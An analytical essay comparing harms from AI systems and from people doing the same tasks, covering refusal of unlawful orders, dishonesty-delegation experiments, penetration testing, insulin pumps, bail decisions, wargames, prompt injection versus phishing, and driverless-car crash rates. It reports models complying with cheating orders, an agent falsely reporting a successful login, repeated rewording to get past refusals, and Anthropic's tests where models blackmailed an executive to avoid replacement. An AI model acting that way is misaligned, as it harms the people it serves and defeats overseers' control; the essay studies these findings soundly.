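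Suppose an AI system had handled the Justice Department's letters. If it had refused to write the letter dismissing Cox and nobody had heard about it, Nixon could have typed the letter himself. Its refusal would have had an effect like Richardson's only if it had become public. A system that followed a rule to obey all lawful orders might not have refused, because Bork thought the order was lawful and a federal judge didn't rule the dismissal illegal until November.

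### How often people obey

Human refusal looks like a weaker safeguard once we count the people who obey. In Stanley Milgram's first published experiment at Yale, an experimenter told 40 men to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but 26 of the men continued to the highest level. Refusal can be much rarer outside the laboratory. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Józefów, Poland, offered to excuse men who did not feel able to shoot the town's Jews. Only about a dozen of roughly 500 stepped forward at first.

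Whether AI systems would be a weaker check than people depends partly on how many actors must obey an order. The table compares people with copies of an imaginary AI model. Each person is assumed to decide independently and to obey with a probability of 65%, the share who obeyed in Milgram's experiment. The model obeys only 5% of such orders, but all its copies respond alike.

| Who receives the order | Chance that all of ten obey | Chance that at least one of three obeys |
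|---|---|---|
| People who decide independently | 1.3% | 96% |
| Copies of one model that respond alike | 5% | 5% |

Nixon's order belongs in the last column, where the model is a far better safeguard than the officials. A coup needs many people at once, so it is closer to the other column. There the model lets the plan through almost four times as often as people would, even though each copy is much less likely than a person to obey. The figures are only illustrative, and people don't really decide independently. In another of Milgram's experiments, two actors posing as participants refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 men then continued to the end. Obedience can spread in the same way, and if all ten people copied the first, the chance that they all obeyed would be 65%.

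### Training AI systems to refuse

A model that reliably refused illegal orders would do better than most groups of people. An AI soldier would have no family for a dictator to threaten and no promotion to hope for. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that agents should be designed to obey human laws, and Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Experiments are needed to show how far current models refuse more often than people, and researchers have begun to run them with dishonest orders.

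An AI system that refuses 95% of illegal orders may still obey someone who keeps rewording the same order. If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds. A soldier who hears the same illegal order 20 times, by contrast, remembers the earlier attempts and may tell someone. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems usually have less information than people about their surroundings, so a leader could more easily deceive them about whether an order is legitimate.

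A more basic problem is that whoever controls the training can remove the refusals. Nixon could replace Richardson but couldn't change his conscience, and the replacement was public. A leader who can retrain an army's robots could change what they refuse to do, and could do it in secret. Trained refusal therefore protects well against most users but poorly against the people in charge of the system, who are the most likely to attempt a coup.

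For this reason, Davidson and colleagues don't rely on training alone. They want outside auditors to look for secret loyalties and armies to buy AI systems from several developers, so that no single developer can control all the weapons through hidden instructions. One of their more practical suggestions is to have junior officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons. A general could then use a large force only by giving orders to many human officers, any of whom could refuse.

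## Experiments that give people and AI systems the same task

Researchers can directly estimate any extra harm an AI system causes by giving it and people the same job and tools, then counting the harm each causes. Company records are a poorer guide because managers decide who gets which work. If a payments company gives its AI agent only the simple invoices, the agent may make fewer errors than the clerks even if it is worse at the job. An experimenter can assign invoices at random so that both get a fair share of the difficult ones.

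Some differences between people and AI systems remain even in a good experiment. For example, researchers can pay a person to follow an order, but a model has no use for the money.

### Dishonest instructions

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether AI agents refuse dishonest orders as often as people do. Most of its experiments use a die-roll game. A participant watches ten rolls on a screen and reports the results, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. In these experiments, an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

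In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions telling a human agent and a chatbot how to report die rolls. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus by following the instructions. The researchers gave the same instructions to language models. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, 42% of the people complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to a summary published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In a further test of such requests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

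Köbis and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income so that 35% of it could go to the Red Cross. The table shows what the human and AI agents declared for them.

| What the instructions asked for | Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | People | 90% | 10% | 1% |
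| Honesty | Model | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| Some cheating | People | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Some cheating | Model | 61% | 30% | 8% |
| Full cheating | People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Full cheating | Model | 35% | 4% | 61% |

The model was far more likely than people to cheat fully when asked to, but it was no less likely to declare everything. This is because many people compromised by cheating a little, which the model rarely did.

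People also strayed from honest instructions more often than the model did, perhaps partly through carelessness. This matters for marginal harm because about 78% of the instructions asked for honesty, 12% for some cheating and 10% for full cheating. With that mix, replacing the people with the model would raise the number of returns that declare nothing from about 4 to 8 in every 100, but lower the number that hide any income from about 20 to 15. If the returns that hid only part of the income hid roughly half of it, the Red Cross would lose about the same amount either way. The model's worse record on the most dishonest requests therefore doesn't show whether the model or the people would do more harm overall.

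The researchers also added reminders to the models' instructions. A general statement that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models in the die-roll game. The most effective reminder was an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. Köbis and colleagues consider this discouraging, because someone would have to write a separate ban for each task. But they gave the reminders only to the models, whereas a company that banned a practice would normally tell its clerks too.

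The human agents were strangers working online for small sums, with no career to lose, so those who refused probably did so more from conscience than from fear of punishment. Real employees might refuse more often because they fear prosecution, or less often because they fear their manager. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so we can't infer from the results how often the models of 2026 would comply.

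### What delegation does to the person giving the orders

Delegating the reports also changed how people behaved. When participants reported the die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reports to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

- About 75% were honest when they had to specify which number to report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest when they chose among honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest examples for the program to learn from.
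- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The results were similar whether delegation was compulsory or optional. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague controls let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. This seems right, though the dial may exaggerate the effect because only one of its seven settings, at the far end, counted as honest. Someone who chose a cautious setting near that end still counted as cheating.

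These figures compare people who used a program with people who did the job themselves. A manager can also give a human a vague order, such as "just hit the target", but the experiments with the dial didn't test this. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked humans and machines for about the same amount of cheating in the die-roll game. In the tax game, they intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of income and human agents 85.0%. So most of the large effect seems to come from delegating with vague controls, which are easier to build into software but not unique to it.

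In another experiment, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. However, 74% of participants in the two language-model studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

### Security professionals and agents on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested people and AI agents on the same live network, which belonged to a university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines. Penetration testers are security professionals who look for weaknesses in a client's computers, with permission, so that the client can fix them. Ten professionals, each paid $2,000, and several AI agents worked from the same kind of virtual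 computer. The study compared their results over about ten hours and scored each finding by how difficult and how serious it was.

| Participant | Findings | Share that were real | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

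ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, runs several agents at once under a supervising model. The version that used several companies' models finished second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and cost $59 an hour to run, about as much as a professional. The version that used only GPT-5 cost $18 an hour and beat five of the professionals. The models are from 2025, so newer ones would probably rank higher.

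The two versions of ARTEMIS were much more likely than the professionals to report something false. Seven of their 22 findings were wrong, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a system when the login had failed. A client can check a false report before acting on it. The same mistake could do more damage if the agent had authority to repair the network, because it might shut down or change a machine that had nothing wrong with it.

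Lin and colleagues saw no person or agent go outside the permitted network or do anything unsafe. But a researcher watched each agent throughout and could stop it at any moment, and university staff also monitored the network. There were also very few runs. An agent that did something unsafe in half its runs would have a 25% chance of completing two without incident. The study is good evidence of capability, but it provides very little evidence of how often an unwatched agent would cause an accident.

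Claude Code and another agent system declined the task, but ARTEMIS did not, even though it used some of the same underlying models. Whether a model refuses can therefore depend on the software around it, so a refusal rate measured in one product may not hold in another.

### Insulin pumps that set their own doses

The cleanest comparison comes from a trial of insulin pumps. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, and both too much and too little are dangerous. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 168 patients into two groups. Everyone had an insulin pump and a continuous glucose sensor, and almost the only difference between the groups was who had the authority to set the dose. For 112 patients, the device adjusted doses by itself using the sensor's readings, while the other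 56 made those decisions themselves.

With the automatic system, glucose stayed within the target range 71% of the time, compared with 59% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gain was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Patients using the system also spent 13 fewer minutes a day with low glucose, so the improvement did not come from accepting more risk.

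The gain was largest at about five in the morning, when the typical patient with the automatic system was in range 89% of the time, compared with 62% for the typical patient without it. This suggests that much of the advantage came from the system working while the patient slept. An adviser would have had to wake the patient to do the same, so here the authority to act made patients safer.

Brown and colleagues recorded more adverse events in the automatic group, but stricter reporting may explain the difference. There were 17 events in that group and 2 in the other, about four times the rate after allowing for the different group sizes. Most involved high glucose after the tube that carries insulin into the body had failed. The researchers suspect that stricter reporting rules applied to the automatic pump because it was an experimental device. Blood tests, which didn't depend on those rules,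 support this explanation. They found raised ketones, a warning sign of too little insulin, on 14 of 20,571 patient-days in the automatic group and on 15 of 10,285 in the other. Differences in reporting are a larger problem when comparing incident reports about AI agents with reports about employees.

The trial also had a small example of one fault affecting many patients. In March 2019 the researchers found a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give a wrong dose when it restarted. They suspended automatic dosing for the 33 patients affected, for a median of 14 days, until an update arrived. Nobody was seriously hurt. Patients make dosing errors too, but one patient's error could not have affected all 33.

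Newer trials have found similar benefits. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven trials of the same kind of system and found a gain of 11.75 points. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) found a gain of 11.5 points across ten trials in young people. The gain was 19.7 points at night and 8.5 during the day.

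De Visser and colleagues also found a possible harm. Seven of the eight cases of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin, occurred with automatic systems. Somewhat more patients used these systems, but not enough to explain the difference. However, some patients in the comparison groups injected their insulin and had no tube that could fail, so the extra cases may come from the pump and not from letting it choose the dose. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review from August 2026, attributes the cases in its trials to failed tubes or incorrect use of the device. But it also reports that 60% of very young children with automatic systems had an adverse event in one trial, against 32% with standard treatment.

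Trials in type 2 diabetes show larger gains but are less useful for isolating the effect of giving the system authority. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials and found a gain of 22 points over conventional treatment. In the largest recent trial, *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, everyone had a sensor, but patients in the comparison group kept their existing method of taking insulin, so some of the benefit may have come from the change of equipment. ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) also reports a warning that users will still have to notice and solve problems with the device.

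The controller in the 2019 trial followed an algorithm that engineers had designed, not one learned from data. Its success shows that authority to act need not add harm, but not that a language model would be as safe. There is little evidence on learned controllers. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot trial in which a neural network kept patients in range 86.1% of the time, against 87.5% for the established algorithm. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes another pilot, in which six adults used a neural network that needed no information about meals and stayed in range 67.7% of the time. That network closely copied the doses of an older algorithm, so it had little freedom to choose unexpected ones.

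### A judge alone, a judge with advice, and a machine alone

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues show how to compare the decisions of a person alone, a person with AI advice and an AI system alone, even when some of the right answers are unknown. They studied a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must post cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge received a recommendation from a scoring system.

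Nobody can observe what people given bail would have done without it, but the researchers only need to know whether advice changes the number of wrong decisions. Call the share of people given bail *b*, the share released without bail and then rearrested *f*, and the share who would be rearrested if everyone were released without bail *q*. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Of the people who would be rearrested, the judge released *f*, so the remaining *q − f* received bail.
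2. All the other people who received bail did not need it. Their share is *b − (q − f)*.
3. Adding the two kinds of error gives *f + b − (q − f)*, or *b + 2f − q*.

Nobody knows *q*, but random selection makes it the same, on average, in cases with and without advice. It therefore cancels out when we subtract one total from the other:

change in wrong decisions = change in b + 2 × change in f

For example, if advice raised the use of bail from 30% to 34% and reduced releases followed by rearrest from 10% to 9%, wrong decisions would rise by 2 percentage points.

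In the real trial, the system's advice made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. When the judge decided without the advice, he or she disagreed with the system in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually because the system was harsher. The court never let the system decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only upper and lower limits for how well it would have done. Even so, they concluded that replacing the judge with the scoring system would have led to worse decisions, with more unnecessary bail. They reached a similar conclusion about a language model.

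Here, handing authority to the scoring system adds harm, because the judge's freedom to reject its recommendation had some value. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the system, though, because it used only nine facts about a person's age and criminal record, while a judge at a hearing can learn more.

### Crisis simulations with human experts

Researchers use wargames to study nuclear crises because they can't run randomised trials of them. The best comparison between AI systems and people is now old. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played a wargame in which they advised a US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. That number fell to 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models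 were less like the experts.

The study's results are mixed, although people often cite it as evidence that language models are more aggressive than humans. In the first part of the game, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more eager to use a new AI weapon, but only for choosing targets. In the second part, the differences formed no clear pattern.

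The researchers had also told each model to imitate a team of humans, so the experiment tested imitation as much as judgement. The models imitated people badly, since describing every player as a pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the simulated team did. Both the experts and the models only made recommendations, so nobody in the game had executive authority.

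The best-known repeat, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose to give way or withdraw.

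Human players might also have used nuclear weapons freely in Payne's game, since nobody would die. These numbers sound alarming because no real leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but real leaders differ from Payne's players in having real weapons as well as in being human. Some of Payne's rules also encouraged escalation. Random accidents could replace a player's choice with a more violent one, and more than half of the games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of the games with one.

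Human players might well have been more restrained. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early American wargames in which computers used nuclear weapons more often than the human players they replaced, but this is only weak evidence about the models of 2026. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) objects that Payne's results reveal little about nuclear conflicts that humans control. This is fair, but the results are still useful for comparing models and for deciding whether to trust one to give advice. To estimate marginal harm, someone would have to have officers or diplomats play the same 21 games.

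A more recent game included people, but in a different role from the AI system. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-played adversary in an Arctic crisis, and experts judged whether it had behaved like Russia. This tested whether an AI system makes a realistic opponent, but not whether it would behave more dangerously than a Russian officer with the same orders.

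### Blackmail tests without a human group

The same gap affects one of the most widely discussed experiments on AI agents. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it called agentic misalignment, in which an AI system deliberately harms the organisation that uses it. In one scenario, a model in charge of a fictional company's email read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

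Anthropic also ran versions of the scenario with neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between the model's goal and the company's, and the blackmail largely disappeared. This shows what triggered the blackmail, but not whether the model was more dangerous than a human would have been, because Anthropic didn't give any people the same emails, and no later study seems to have done so.

Without a human comparison group, the 96% figure could support very different conclusions. If 2% of people in the same position would have resorted to blackmail, the model would be far more dangerous than an employee with the same access. If 90% of people taking part in the exercise would have done it, the scenario would mostly show that players take the one obvious way out when a story offers it. The ordinary record of office workers isn't a fair baseline. Many employees learn that they are about to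 lose their jobs and few of them blackmail anyone, which seems much closer to the first possibility, but few of them also find compromising emails the same day.

A human version would be difficult to design. Researchers would have to decide whether replacing a model corresponds to dismissing an employee or to killing one, and people behave very differently under those two threats. Participants would also know that they were in an experiment. Such knowledge may matter for models too. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in about 7% of runs in which it stated that the situation was a test. This difference doesn't prove what a model would do in a real company, but it is a reason to tell human participants as little as possible about the study's purpose.

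Even an imperfect experiment would help. Volunteers could manage a fictional company's inbox for a week, with pay that depended on keeping the job, and read the same emails the models were given. If very few of them threatened the executive, that would be good evidence that people and the models of 2025 behave differently. It would be weaker evidence about later models, because developers can train against a scenario once it is public.

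### Planted instructions and phishing

Existing tests don't allow a fair comparison of how often phishing emails fool employees and how often hidden instructions fool AI agents.

Companies test their staff by sending fake phishing emails. The share of staff who click ranges from a few per cent to around a third, mainly because some emails are much more tempting than others. Developers test agents by planting hostile instructions in material the agents read. The share of these attacks that succeed also varies widely, depending on the model, its safeguards and the number of attempts. The ranges for people and agents overlap, so neither group is clearly harder to fool.

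The two kinds of test also measure different outcomes. An employee who clicks a link has often not yet caused a loss, because they may still notice that the login page looks wrong. An agent that follows a planted instruction to forward a file has already caused the loss, so adjusting for this difference would make agents look worse. But the attackers in a test of agents may revise their text many times until it works, while an employee in a phishing exercise usually receives one standard email. Adjusting for that difference would make agents look better.

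An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across messages. Suppose each of 20 deceptive messages fools 5% of employees, while one of them fools every copy of an AI agent and the other 19 fool none. Both groups fail 5% of the time on average. But a criminal who can first test the messages on a private copy of the agent will send only the one that works, which raises the success rate to 100% against the agent but leaves it at 5% against employees. A fair test should therefore report the success rate of the most effective message as well as the average, for both people and agents.

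An agent that reads every incoming invoice in full will also encounter every planted instruction, while a busy clerk may skim past most of them. Hidden text may not be visible to a person at all. In a direct test, researchers would send the same invoices with planted instructions to clerks and agents with the same authority to pay, and measure how much money reached the wrong account.

### What short tasks leave out

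Experiments must be large to detect rare harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between its clerks' error rate of 0.2% and its agent's rate of 0.05%, the payments company would need about 8,700 payments handled by the clerks and as many by the agent. That calculation assumes errors are independent, so a trial of this size would probably still miss a rare shared fault.

Running a model many times doesn't solve this problem. The 975 human agents in Köbis and colleagues' study were different people, so their average is evidence about people in general. A thousand runs of GPT-4 give a precise figure for GPT-4 but almost no information about how the next model will behave.

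Most of the experiments with language models were also short. The die-roll game had ten rolls, and the comparison on the university network covered about ten hours. The insulin trials lasted much longer, up to two years in de Visser and colleagues' review, and the extra time was useful. The last patient in Brown and colleagues' trial joined in October 2018, but the dosing error was not discovered until March 2019.

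Giving people and AI systems the same amount of work removes some of the differences an experiment may be meant to measure. Lin and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons in security missed the most important added risk, which comes from agents' speed and the ease of running many at once. In their study, ARTEMIS could run up to eight agents in parallel, but only on one network and with a person watching. Nobody has compared a thousand agents with the number of professionals a company could hire for the same money.

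Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks gave nobody a chance to collude or work in a team. A clerk who refuses to send a forged payment may also warn a colleague, but an experiment in which everyone works alone can't measure the effect of that warning.

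## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Driving is the best-measured case of an AI system using a dangerous tool that people also use. Police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, and since 2021 US companies have had to report crashes involving their driverless cars to NHTSA. But nobody assigns trips to people and software at random, so the two sets of records need a lot of adjustment before they are comparable. The tools also differ somewhat, because a Waymo car has sensors that cover every direction at once. A comparison with human drivers therefore measures the software and its sensors together.

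### Making crash rates comparable

Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per mile has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Companies don't have to publish their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough for outsiders to calculate its crash rate per mile.

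A fair comparison also needs human and driverless miles from similar areas and types of road. People crash more often in dense city centres than in quieter areas, and crash rates on freeways differ from those on ordinary streets. Waymo offered no driverless freeway trips until 2025, so researchers usually leave freeways out of the human figures too.

A driverless car company's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human rate it is compared with should count crashed cars too. This is easy to confuse with counting crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed car per 100. Waymo notes that for the whole United States in 2022, counting crashed cars instead of crashes raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

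The most important adjustment is for minor crashes. People don't tell the police about roughly half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. But until June 2025, driverless car companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Comparing the two records without an adjustment would make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

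### The insurance institute's study

The most useful independent comparison comes from IIHS researchers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 as follows:

1. They merged duplicate reports, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a person was driving, along with two that had too little description. This left 736.
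3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on its side. Counting doubtful cases as reportable, 159 crashes passed, or 22%.
4. They kept the 64 of these that involved Waymo cars with no human driver, because only Waymo had published its mileage.
5. They divided by Waymo's 50 million driverless miles and compared the result with the rate for human drivers, who had driven 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways.

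| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result means very little, because human drivers would have had about two crashes over the same distance. The Phoenix result may make Waymo look somewhat better than it is, since Arizona requires drivers to report crashes that cause $300 of damage, against $1,000 in California and Texas. The overall figure has an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%, which accounts only for chance.

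Waymo and the human drivers divided their miles differently among the cities, but this hardly affects the comparison. If people with each city's average crash rate had driven Waymo's miles there, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report matters much more. Before they applied that filter, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. Afterwards 64 crashes remained, which put Waymo well below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues also looked for signs of police involvement in the crashes they had judged too minor to report, and found them in 16%. If that share applies to the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they rejected, adding back the ones with signs of police involvement would raise the total from 64 to about 113. Waymo's rate would still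 be 44% below the human one, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Waymo has an advantage, though its size is uncertain.

Waymo cars ran into the vehicle in front at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did, though this figure is based on only two crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars 13 times, which is 40% below the rate for human-driven cars, but chance could explain that difference. Crashes with cyclists were the only type with a higher rate for Waymo cars than for human drivers. There were only three, and the federal rules covered even very slight contact with a cyclist.

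*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates. This requires no mileage data, so it can include every company. Human drivers in rear-end crashes are equally likely to be in the front or the rear car. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were in front about eight times as often as they were behind.

Jang also found reason for caution about companies' own accounts of their crashes. In 26 cases, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car was the one that hit, but a language model that read the companies' descriptions recognised this in only seven. Teoh and colleagues relied on similar descriptions to judge who hit whom, so they may have underestimated how often Waymo's cars did the hitting, though this would not change the total number of crashes.

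### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, on surface streets in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows of the table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

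| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed earlier version of this comparison, covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. No type of crash was significantly more common with Waymo.

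Waymo's own researchers produced these results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, lists Waymo addresses for all six authors. The crash reports are public and anyone can repeat the calculation, so the company couldn't easily hide a bad result in the arithmetic. But the mileage comes only from Waymo, and IIHS used it too, so an independent study of Waymo is independent only in how it counts and classifies crashes.

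Waymo's analysis and the IIHS study find similar reductions in injuries, 82% and 81%, but they use very different human benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study's is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported injuries, which raises the human rate by about half. Location probably explains most of the remaining gap. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the streets where its taxis drive most, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Adjusting for location is sensible, but Waymo's claimed 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on it.

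Another complication is that many driverless cars are empty. In the IIHS comparison, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes in which airbags open have fallen as much as those with injuries. This shows that empty seats can't account for most of the reduction in injury crashes.

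These figures also don't show who caused the crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes serious enough to cause an injury or open an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo car, usually from behind. Most of Waymo's own mistakes involved driving too cautiously.

Excessive caution can still hurt people. In October 2025 a Waymo car that wasn't qualified for freeways took a wrong turn onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, a driver going around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

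This crash would not count against Waymo in the company's comparison, because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo car. Police records also leave out vehicles that cause a crash without being hit, so the same rule applies to human drivers. But if driverless cars stop in strange places more often than human drivers do, the rule leaves out more of the harm they cause.

### Average, careful and professional drivers

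The human figures so far come from average drivers, not the careful and competent ones in the British legal standard. Streetsblog USA criticises this baseline as too low in the title of its article *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). Teoh and colleagues accept that the baseline measures how people actually drive, not how well a person could drive.

Nobody can yet calculate a crash rate for careful drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. But to match Waymo's rate in the IIHS study, careful drivers would have to crash at 32% of the average rate. Suppose drunk, tired and distracted driving accounts for 20% of miles and 60% of crashes. Careful drivers would then have 40% of crashes in 80% of miles, which is half the average rate and still higher than Waymo's. To match Waymo, they could account for no more than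 about 26% of all crashes.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that Waymo believes an attentive human would have hit the child harder. Waymo's comparison uses a simulated driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger, rather than a crash rate. Federal investigators are still examining the crash, and the comparison is only the company's estimate until they or others test the simulation.

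Some of Waymo's advantage could come from driving newer cars, since many older ones lack automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that tested this using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared only with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so having newer cars explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

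The most natural baseline for a robotaxi is probably a professional driver. Impact NYC reported in 2026 that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire drivers but significantly more crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, says the result is wrong, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Waymo's published driverless mileage includes none in New York, so the result compares different cities as well as different drivers. Waymo has also had so few serious crashes that one or two more would change its rate a lot. The comparison is still worth making, but Waymo itself says that no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers are complete enough to make it across many kinds of crash.

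### What the mileage can establish about deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a very good record takes a long time to become convincing. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles a fleet would need. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of *r* per mile and drives *m* miles, then

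probability of no deaths = e^(−rm)

A fleet that is only as safe as human drivers could, by luck, drive many miles without a death. For 95% confidence that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, the probability of such luck must be no more than 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives rm = 3.0, and dividing that by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles without a death.

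Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly this distance, but the calculation requires that nobody has died. Each death raises the number of miles needed for the same confidence:

| Deaths | Miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 |
| 1 | 435 |
| 2 | 578 |
| 3 | 711 |

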